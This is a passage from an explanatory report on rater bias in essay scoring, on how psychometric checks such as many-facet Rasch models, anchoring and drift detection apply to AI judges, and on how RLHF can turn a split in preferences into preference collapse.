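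The method works only if the raters are linked by shared answers. If one rater reads the essays from one school, another reads those from a second school, and no essay goes to both, the model can't separate the first rater's harshness from the first school's weakness. Double-scored essays provide the link, as do pre-scored answers that every rater sees. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* suggests this kind of statistical adjustment as an alternative to having two people score every answer and resolving all the differences.

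The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe with everyone. It also ignores the order of marking, although a rater may compare each essay with the one before it or become less discriminating with fatigue. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) sets out and relaxes these strong assumptions. Its extended model estimates how consistent each rater is, how a rater's severity varies from one person to another, and how scores depend on the previous case.

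The assumption of constant severity matters most for unusual answers. If a rater is harsh only toward essays without a conventional structure, the standard model treats that harshness as applying to all the rater's essays. The correction then raises the scores of the unconventional essays too little and the rest too much. The strict examiner in the Thai study, who gave much lower marks than the others for one omission and similar marks elsewhere, would create this problem.

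### Fit statistics

Fit statistics show when a rater departs from the model. The most common one, infit, compares the size of the rater's surprises with the size the model predicts:

infit = Σ(X − E)² / ΣW

For each piece of work, X is the score the rater gave, E is the score the model predicted and W is the variance it predicted. An infit of 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much as predicted. Bannò and colleagues accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, a common rule of thumb.

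Suppose that, in the example, the programme already knows the lenient rater's severity from earlier work. The rater now scores ten essays of quality 1.0, giving each the lower score (0) or the higher score (1). Under the model, the expected average is 0.82, and each score has a variance of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15.

| Higher scores out of ten | Infit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | More uniform than expected |
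| 8 | 1.09 | About as expected |
| 6 | 1.95 | More surprises than expected |

Ten essays are too few to judge a real rater, but they show what affects infit. A very low value can come from a rater who keeps choosing the same safe score, while a high value can come from one who is careless or applies a different standard to some of the essays. Infit adds up squared surprises, so it doesn't show what caused them.

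Bannò and colleagues used infit to select raters for a set of 140 essays, almost all by learners of English. Eighty trained raters, with varied first languages and occupations, had scored every essay overall and on ten aspects of writing. Only 12 of the 80 had an acceptable infit on all 11 scores. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall score was 0.297 among all 80 raters and 0.579 among the selected 12.

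Much of that strictness comes from requiring raters to pass every check. If the 11 checks were independent, a rater with an 84% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about 15% of the time, which is the share of raters that remained. The researchers wanted a stable reference for comparing AI and human scores, and a consistent group of raters is useful for that. But the selection would have removed both careless raters and thoughtful dissenters so, as in the Thai examination, the higher alpha doesn't show that the remaining raters have a better standard.

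### What happens to unusual answers

Testing organisations often use "unusual" or "atypical" to mean that an answer is hard to score, not that it is original. ETS's main examples of such answers in automated scoring are those that are off-topic, memorised or of an odd length. ETS's *Hand Scoring Training* describes scoring guides in California that include a table of condition codes explaining how to score unusual responses. When a rater is unsure, ETS recommends passing the answer to someone more expert.

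The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the state decides which school test answers need a human scorer. An automated engine, trained on earlier answers that people had scored, scores every English-language answer first. At least 25% of the answers then go to human scorers. These include answers for which the engine has low confidence, often because they fall on the border between two scores, and answers to which it has assigned a condition code. It assigns a code if, for instance, an answer's vocabulary doesn't overlap with that of the training answers. A human score replaces the engine's.

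An answer that the engine flags as unfamiliar therefore gets a second opinion instead of a low score. This is a good principle, but it doesn't protect unusual answers that the engine fails to flag. An essay that makes a surprising argument in ordinary words could receive no code, and the engine might give it a wrong score with high confidence. Up to three quarters of answers may receive no human reading unless the school district requests a rescore. The district pays a fee for the rescore, which the state waives if the score changes.

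The handover may also fail to correct the engine's mistake, because Texas trains its human scorers on sample answers too. A scorer who has never seen a good essay of a particular kind may make the same mistake as the engine.

### How creativity tests score originality

Ordinary exams can reward an original essay without measuring its originality. The summary version of the ETS essay rubric is about how well an essay conveys meaning, so an original idea earns credit only if it helps convey that meaning. Psychologists who study creativity need to score originality directly, and they mainly use two methods.

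One way to score originality without relying on a rater's taste is to count how rare each idea is. In the Alternate Uses Task, people list uses for a common object, such as a brick. A use earns credit for originality only if few people mention it, so building a wall earns nothing. But the score depends on the size of the group. Suppose 2% of people would think of grinding a brick into pigment. Someone who thinks of it has a 68% chance of being the only one in a group of 20, but practically no chance in a group of 1,000. A cut-off based on a percentage is more stable than one that requires an idea to be unique.

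Rarity also doesn't measure quality. Some suggestions, such as eating the brick for breakfast, are rare because they are bad. Researchers who want to measure creativity therefore need a separate judgment of whether an idea would work, which brings back the raters' preferences.

The other method relies on expert consensus. In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, experts in the field independently rate a set of works using their own sense of what is creative, with no rubric or training toward a common standard. The researcher checks how well they agree and then averages their ratings. Because nobody has taught them to agree, their agreement is better evidence of a quality that experts recognise than agreement among trained raters would be.

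But here too, an average can hide disagreement, and a poem that experts disagree about may be more original than one they all find middling. Reporting the spread of ratings beside the average would show that disagreement with almost no extra work.

### The cost of training raters to one standard

Rubrics and training make scores more consistent partly by reducing what raters have to judge. In a reading test example from the Center for Assessment, a response originally needed a thorough and accurate explanation with at least two details that clearly supported the argument to meet the top description. Under the revised rubric, it needed "the required concept" and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

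The Center for Assessment considers the revised scores just as valid, which is plausible for a question with one required concept. For a more open question, the same change could exclude good answers built on a different concept, and it would stop raters from rewarding an especially thorough explanation. The higher agreement would not distinguish between the two cases.

ETS recommends hiring raters from many demographic groups because broad perspectives can reduce bias, but it requires all of them to reproduce the same consensus scores before they can start work. Their different perspectives can therefore affect the results only where the rubric and samples leave room for judgement. To get more of the benefit, a programme could include the same range of people on the committee that writes the rubric and agrees on the sample scores.

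Palermo's finding that experience and education did not predict accuracy is weak evidence that training erases differences between raters. Accuracy in the study means closeness to the expert score, so a rater with a well-reasoned alternative reading counts as inaccurate. The qualifying test had also already excluded the raters who disagreed with the experts most often. A more direct test would have people score the same cases before and after training, using cases the rubric does not cover, and explain their scores each time. If raters who had given good reasons for a minority reading dropped it after training, the programme would have removed a legitimate difference.

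Examiners have a strong reason to hold all readers to a single standard despite this drawback. A student usually submits one essay and gets one score, and it would be unfair for that score to depend on who read the essay. The argument for a single standard is weaker when the scores will shape a model that writes for millions of people, who can reasonably want different things.

### A bias that every rater shares

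A many-facet Rasch model compares raters with one another, so it can't detect a preference they all share. The report *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) describes this kind of analysis as examining raters "within a normative framework", where the norm comes from the group of raters.

The simplest case is severity that all raters share. If every rater became harsher by 0.5 and every essay better by 0.5, the two changes would cancel in the formula and the probabilities would stay the same. The analyst therefore can't tell from the scores which description is true and has to choose a zero point, often by setting the average severity to zero.

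The model also can't detect a bias against unusual work if all the raters share it. Suppose a conventional essay and an unusual one both have a quality of 1.0, but every rater treats the unusual one as if it were 0.7 worse. The lenient rater's probability of giving it the higher score falls from 0.82 to 0.69, and the severe rater's falls from 0.50 to 0.33. These are the same probabilities as for a conventional essay with a quality of 0.3, so the model would estimate a lower quality for the unusual essay, and both raters would have a good infit. Adding more raters with the same bias would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

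Automated scoring can inherit rater bias. ETS builds its scoring engines to predict human ratings, and Texas requires its engine to agree with people as often as people agree with one another. ETS defines the human true score as the average of all the ratings that trained raters could give. By that definition, a preference that all trained raters share is part of the true score, so an engine that copied it perfectly would seem to have no error.

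The agreement figures from the ETS essay test may be weak evidence of shared preferences among raters. If raters' errors were independent and the expert scores were perfect, the correlation between two raters would be about the square of each rater's correlation with the experts. Treating the kappas as correlations, agreement of 0.78 to 0.85 with the experts would imply agreement of only 0.61 to 0.72 between raters. Actual agreement between raters was 0.73 to 0.83, so they may have departed from the experts in the same direction. Errors in the expert scores could also explain the gap, as could differences between the pre-scored essays and the random sample that two raters scored.

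Expert scores can't expose a bias that the experts share with ordinary raters. ETS also compares essay scores with results from other parts of the test, but a student's multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of whether an unusual essay deserved a higher mark. A more informative experiment would use pairs of essays that make the same argument with the same evidence, one in a conventional form and one in an unusual form. The programme would place the two versions in different raters' queues and compare the scores. Readers from outside the programme, including some who enjoy unconventional writing, would need to confirm that the two versions were equally good.

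## Rater-bias checks applied to AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough for every judge to score every essay. A judge's low average therefore can't come from getting a weaker batch than the other judges, as it can with human raters. Sunkavalli used this approach in a pre-registered audit of 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The audit cost about $460 to run.

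The 2,377 essays came from two sources. Brazilian students had written 977 of them in Portuguese as practice for ENEM, a national exam scored out of 200 points on each of five skills, and each of these essays had one set of human scores. The other 1,400 were English essays from four sets in a public collection, and two trained raters had scored each essay. All 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays three times, and 11 of them also scored the English essays three times.

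### A large difference that correlation misses

On the Brazilian essays, which were scored on a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

An AI judge, like a severe human rater, can give lower scores without lowering its correlation, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In the audit, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average.

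In Sunkavalli's data, trained human raters differed much less in severity than the AI judges. On each English set, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. The highest and lowest of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large. But *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that human raters varied more in severity than AI raters. Even so, with two raters and two tasks, the AI scores were less reliable than the human scores, at 0.71 against 0.81.

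A judge's severity affects narrowing less than its size suggests. Training responds to differences in reward between answers to the same request, and a judge that takes 189 points off every answer produces the same differences as one that takes off none. Severity does matter when a developer keeps only the training examples that score above a fixed threshold, because a harsh judge will reject more of them.

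Judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the Brazilian scores. Another 14.3% came from judges being harsher or more lenient toward particular essays than their usual severity would predict. Subtracting each judge's average severity removes the first part of the variation but leaves the second, which can change the winning answer.

### Do judges avoid the ends of the scale?

Scale compression could reduce variety more directly. If a judge gives a 4 to both an excellent essay and a solid one, the scores no longer reflect the difference in quality, and a slight preference for familiar wording can decide which essay training favours.

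In the Brazilian results, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below them on the strongest fifth. This pattern could reflect severe compression, but regression to the mean would also produce it. Human scores are partly luck, and the essays with the highest scores include many lucky ones. If a generous reader gives 800 to an essay worth 700, a judge that gives it 700 is right but appears 100 points too harsh.

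The English essays allow a fairer test. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors do not depend on the grouping. Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, where all 11 judges became harsher as the essays improved. A third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, which consists of long narratives, judges tended to become more lenient as the essays improved. The 62 and 216 points are therefore upper bounds, and developers can't assume that judges compress scores on a new task.

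*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found compression in a medical task. Patients draw a clock, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. The AI models tended to give a 1 to drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to drawings that humans scored 5. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, so an agreement rate that tolerates one-point differences would hide this compression. Showing 30 scored examples to GPT-5, five for each score, did not remove it, which is discouraging because scored examples are a main tool for training human raters. However, Zhang and colleagues selected about 100 drawings at each human score and measured errors against that same score, so regression to the mean could again explain part of the result.

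Which rater's scores look compressed can depend on whose scores are used to group the items. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human scores looked more compressed than the AI judge's, but the items were grouped by the judge's score. *MAGIC* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing the overall spread of essay scores. A small Gemma model's scores stayed near the middle, while human scores covered the full range, although random error also widens the spread of human scores.

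Even real compression is different from typicality bias. Halving every reward gap has the same effect on the ideal trained model as doubling β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would preserve more variety. Compression does harm if it shrinks the gaps due to quality but not those due to familiarity, or if it lowers the scores of unusual answers more than those of ordinary ones. None of these studies labelled answers as typical or unusual, so we can't tell from them whether either happens.

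### Halo and separate calls

The halo effect could also put unusual answers at a disadvantage. A judge that marks an essay down for its odd form might also give it lower scores for evidence and grammar.

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that AI judges show more halo than trained human raters. After accounting for essay quality, the correlation between a rater's scores for different skills averaged 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for the human raters. The difference only just passed the margin set in advance, and the AI judges scored Brazilian essays while the human raters scored English ones.

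The result reversed when the judges and the human raters scored the same traits of the same English essays. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher human value on either set.

There is therefore no credible evidence that the judges' halo exceeds that of trained people, but Sunkavalli considers the question open. The second comparison was not part of the original plan, and the estimates depend heavily on which raters the statistical model includes. The same people had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when modelled alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when modelled with the judges.

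Scoring each skill in a separate call reduced the halo effect, whether or not AI judges show more of it than human raters do. Across six of the cheaper judges, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This method takes five calls per essay instead of one. It also can't remove a preference that affects each skill separately, such as marking down unfamiliar phrasing under both style and clarity.

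### When the judge is replaced by a new version

Human raters' standards usually drift gradually, but an AI judge can change suddenly when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian essays.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
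| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Some of the difference could come from the hosting software rather than the models. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before.

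Sunkavalli predicted that severity would change but agreement with the human scores would not, yet agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. However, the agreement measure is sensitive to severity, and the correlations with human scores changed by no more than 0.03, so the new versions ranked essays about as well as the old ones. For training, these small changes in correlation are less worrying than the changes in average score, although two judges with the same correlation can still favour different essays.

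Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift would take about 100 essays. These samples are far smaller than the 2,000 old essays that ETS mixed into its queue to check for drift in human scoring, partly because both versions can score the same essays.

However, the test requires access to both versions of the judge. Sunkavalli lost access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only 11 judges scored the English essays. A developer who has stored the old judge's scores on a fixed set can still make the comparison after losing access.

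### What human-scored anchors can correct

The simplest way to correct a judge's severity is to have people score a sample of essays, called anchors, and subtract the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs from the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli tested this method and two more flexible ones on essays outside the anchor sample. Linear equating adjusts the spread of the judge's scores as well as their average, and equipercentile equating matches their distribution to that of the human scores, percentile by percentile.

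| Correction, using 100 anchors | Typical error in points, average of all judges | Essays wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Essays wrongly passed by Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The last two columns show percentages of all essays, and the pass mark is 600. Nova Lite is the most severe of the cheaper judges, and the correction prevented most of its wrongful fails. But the correction also caused more wrongful passes, so 26% of essays were still wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

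More anchors would help little. The error was already down to 167 points with ten anchors, and going from 30 to 100 reduced it only from 162 to 160. The typical error here is the root mean square, which separates into two parts:

error² = (average difference)² + (remaining error)²

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, had an error of 243 and an average difference of 189 from the human scores. Removing the average difference leaves an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, had an error of 183 and an average difference of 30, which leaves about 181. Once severity is removed, Claude's scores are therefore closer to the human scores than Llama's. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays and from noise in both the human and AI scores.

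A correction for severity also may not work under another rubric. When 11 judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity relative to one another changed, in some cases by most of a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the rubric barely changed how the judges ranked in severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. A developer who edits the judge's instructions should therefore repeat the calibration.

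### Agreement on quality, disagreement on difficult cases

The many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of work from the severity of raters, and can also show where AI judges and people find scoring difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open models had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The paper fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings.

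The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers used only the three human experts and the seven largest judges. They then measured how hard each case was:

H = (1/R) × Σ |y − ŷ|

y is the score a rater gave one summary on one criterion, ŷ is the score the model predicted for that rater, and R is the number of raters. A high H means raters departed from their usual patterns. The rank correlation between H for people and H for judges was only 0.09, and it was the same for the experts and larger judges.

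Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because an average over three experts is a rough measure of difficulty. Comparing H between two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could be. The differences between criteria are clearer. Consistency with the article was hard for judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for judges in 35% and for people in 57%. "Hard" here means above the group's own median, so the results don't show that judges disagree less than people about coherence in absolute terms. They suggest that disagreement among these judges is a poor guide to where people would disagree.

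Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for judges, so that a developer could send those cases to a person. Their classifier scored 0.63, where random guessing scores 0.5, so it would miss many of the cases that need a person. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Measuring judges on a human scale

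A Rasch model fitted to one group of raters can't detect a preference they all share. For AI judges, human ratings can partly solve this problem by providing an outside scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used social media comments that thousands of people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings, then placed nine language models on that scale.

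All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. A scale built only from the models' ratings would have shown which models were stricter than others, but not that all of them were stricter than the median person. That scale's ranking of the comments closely matched the human ranking (correlation 0.92), so comparing rankings would not have revealed the difference either.

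The models' severity also varied by question, so a single severity score can't describe them. Relative to their overall tendency, they were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" and less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence.

The models agreed closely on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), but they didn't use its scale properly. The thresholds between response options were out of order, so a stronger response didn't consistently require a more hateful comment. This can happen with people as well. The collection's genocide question was reduced from five options to two because human raters hadn't used the five in a consistent order.

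Sachdeva and Boudol then tested whether the models treated comments differently depending on the group they targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a statistically significant difference. All nine models were more likely to label comments about Muslims as hateful than the models' general severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. A similar test could reveal typicality bias if researchers replaced the targeted groups with typical and unusual answers, then measured whether a judge is harsher toward the unusual ones than people are.

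### Correcting many groups at once

Multicalibration goes beyond measuring such differences and corrects a judge's confidence in many groups of answers at once. When a calibrated judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer it 70% of the time. But errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance in a set of comparisons, and the first answer is the longer one in half of them. People prefer it 55% of the time when it is longer and 85% when it is shorter. The judge looks calibrated overall, but its estimate is 15 points too high when the first answer is longer and 15 points too low when it is shorter.

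*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines the bias for a group g as the largest such error at any level of confidence:

bias(g) = max over I of |E[Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) in I]|

X is a request with two answers, and f(X) is the judge's confidence in the first. Y is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and I is a range of confidence, such as 60% to 70%. In the example, the correction would change the judge's 70% confidence to 55% in one group and 85% in the other.

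The researchers' method converts each pair of answers into numbers that represent how the two differ, then looks for regions where the judge's confidence is systematically wrong, so they don't have to name every group in advance. On five datasets of human preferences, it cut the median error linked to answer order by 64%, to length by 60% and to the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Adding information about which answers were longer reduced the error linked to length by about another third.

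In principle, the same method could correct a judge that penalises unusual answers more than people do. But its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, such as unusual answers. It can also miss a bias if the numbers representing the answers don't capture the bias's pattern.

The larger limitation is that the judge is calibrated to human choices. If people also favour familiar wording, so will a perfectly calibrated judge. Its probabilities can show that people's preferences are split, which a simple verdict would not, but a system that always picks the more probable winner would still discard the minority's choice.

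### Several judges, few independent votes

Testing programmes often use a second rater to catch the first one's mistakes. This works well if the two make different mistakes, and much less well if they make the same ones. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent votes when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one vote when ρ = 1.

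In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Their ten-judge panel used five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
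|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, answer pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Judges from different companies still tended to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. When all nine judges agreed on a sentence pair, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Methods that gave some judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, apart from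 one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same sentence pairs, based on drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given each item rather than tracking ten individual people. An "error" is any departure from the human majority, so nine judges that shared a reasonable minority reading would all be counted as making the same mistake. Such shared readings probably aren't the main reason the judges provided so few effective votes, because they provided only 2.7 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

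Wrong reference labels could also inflate the correlation among the best judges. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors had little effect on the correlation among the small models. But the three leading judges were right about 92% of the time, so a few bad labels could account for a large share of their apparent errors.

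Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent votes, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of general answer pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, but it did best on pairs about safety, where the leading models were less accurate.

### Which human safeguards carry over

Safeguards that compare a rater with human scores also work well for AI judges. An AI judge can score the same anchor essays as often as a developer likes, and re-scoring a fixed set after an update to detect drift costs less than the equivalent check on people. Anchoring a Rasch model to human ratings can reveal a bias that all the AI judges share, provided the human raters don't share it.

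A random sample of anchors may include too few unusual essays to reveal a bias against them. If 5% of essays are unusual, 100 random anchors will contain about five. With a remaining error of 150 points per essay, the estimated difference for those five would have a standard error of about 67 points, so a 50-point penalty on unusual essays could easily go unnoticed. Including more unusual essays among the anchors would solve this problem, as long as the developer reports their results separately.

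Double scoring works poorly when applied to AI judges. Suppose two judges choose between pairs of answers, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second judge would disagree with 92% of the first one's mistakes, and a person could settle those disagreements. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading judges made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At that rate, both judges would be wrong on about 4.9% of pairs, and the second would disagree with only about 38% of the first one's mistakes. The judges would agree on the rest, so no person would review them.

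Averaging repeated scores has a similar weakness. Most judges in Sunkavalli's audit were consistent after a single scoring, so repetition made their scores only slightly more stable and no closer to human scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that panels, agreement statistics and swapping the order of answers also fail to remove a bias that all the judges share. In that study, for example, the correlation between an answer's length and its verbosity rating was 0.87 for AI judges but 0.44 for people. Adding more of these judges would make the panel's average more precise, but it would still differ from people's ratings. Human review would therefore have to include a random sample of cases on which the judges agree. At Kohli's error rate, 100 such cases would contain about nine mistakes.

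Correcting for severity can't restore an interpretation that no judge applied. In the Thai bar examination, Claude 4.6 Opus marked the twelve undisputed answers an average of only 0.42 marks higher than examiner A, the strict examiner. Subtracting 0.42 would lower Claude's marks for the three disputed answers to about 5.1, 6.6 and 5.1, still far from A's 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting enough to match A on those answers would make Claude's marks for the other twelve far too low. Equating methods don't help either, because they give the same corrected mark to any two answers that Claude marked the same, whether or not they cite the decisive section of the law.

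A correction that uses the text of the answers could learn to treat the omission differently, but only if the human marks it learns from do so too. Training it on the average of the three examiners' marks would teach it a compromise that none of them held.

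## Which values survive training on AI feedback

People who disagree about whether voting should be compulsory have no shared regulation to argue from, unlike examiners who disagree about a mark. A model that serves people on all sides of the voting question therefore needs some other way to handle their disagreement.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from a particular point of view, such as a libertarian one, when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of a country favours compulsory voting, the model argues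 for it in 60% of its replies to that question.

A single score can reward Overton pluralism, because one reply can contain several views. If there are four reasonable positions on compulsory voting and a reply covers three, a judge could give it 0.75 for coverage and deduct marks for any unreasonable position it includes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach one small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their answers.

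Somebody still has to list the reasonable positions. If the list includes unreasonable ones, the model learns false balance, and if it leaves out reasonable ones, the judge won't notice when an answer omits them. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so a reward based on ordinary preferences may favour replies that confidently take one side.

A score can reward steerability only if the judge considers which view the user requested. An essay against compulsory voting should score well when a user asks for the libertarian case and badly when the user asks for the opposing case. A reward model that gives the essay the same score for both requests can't train a model to be steerable.

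Distributional pluralism is the hardest kind to reward. A judge that reads a single reply arguing for compulsory voting can't tell whether the model argues that way 60% of the time or always. Training can still produce the right proportions, but only if the difference in reward between replies for and against happens to lead to the right probabilities.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply X, which supports compulsory voting, and 40% prefer reply Y, which opposes it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives X a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A perfectly trained model multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so:

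new odds = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, its odds of giving X after training are 1.5 to 1 at β = 1, so X appears 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The table shows how often the trained model gives X.

| Starting share of X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
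| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

Only one of these nine results matches the raters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the standard objective reproduces the reward model's preferences when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly divided. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer virtually disappears, preference collapse. With no penalty (β = 0), a 51% majority is enough to cause it. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because 0.41 is already the correct reward gap for a 60–40 split.

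Starting models rarely assign similar probabilities to two particular replies. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, one reply was usually overwhelmingly more likely than the other under the model. They suspect that this is partly due to differences in length. If every token has a probability of one half, a reply that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

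This probably exaggerates the imbalance between views, though. There are many ways to write a long reply against compulsory voting, and a model can favour that position overall while giving each wording a tiny probability. To measure how often a model expresses a view before training, researchers would have to sample many replies and count how many express it.

With more than two replies, a single reward doesn't always side with the majority. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), which found that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option's score depends on how often it beats each of its rivals. Suppose raters also see a compromise reply, which suggests making election day a public holiday. If 60% rank the replies "for, compromise, against" and 40% rank them "compromise, against, for", the results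 are:

| Reply | Share preferring it to each rival | Total |
|---|---|---|
| For | 60% over compromise, 60% over against | 120 |
| Compromise | 40% over for, 100% over against | 140 |
| Against | 40% over for, 0% over compromise | 40 |

The compromise receives the highest reward, although 60% of raters like the reply in favour best. If the developer had left out the reply against, the reply in favour would have received it. The choice of replies to compare can therefore determine which view training promotes, even if no rater changes their mind.

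### When one group supplies most of the ratings

The split may also run between groups that want different things across many requests. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on how badly one reward model must fit such a group:

reward error ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent an answer. If ε and D stay the same, the minimum error for a group that supplies 10% of the ratings is 1.8 times the minimum for a group that supplies half.

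The researchers then trained reward models on ratings from two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, varying the groups' proportions. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy a developer would see on test data with the same mix of users as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy on the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
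| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model is less accurate than a coin toss for the minority. Its overall accuracy is the same as when the groups were equal, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of the ratings favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The model, trained on a single reward, wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can easily be both positive and short, so the model could have satisfied the minority with very little loss to the majority.

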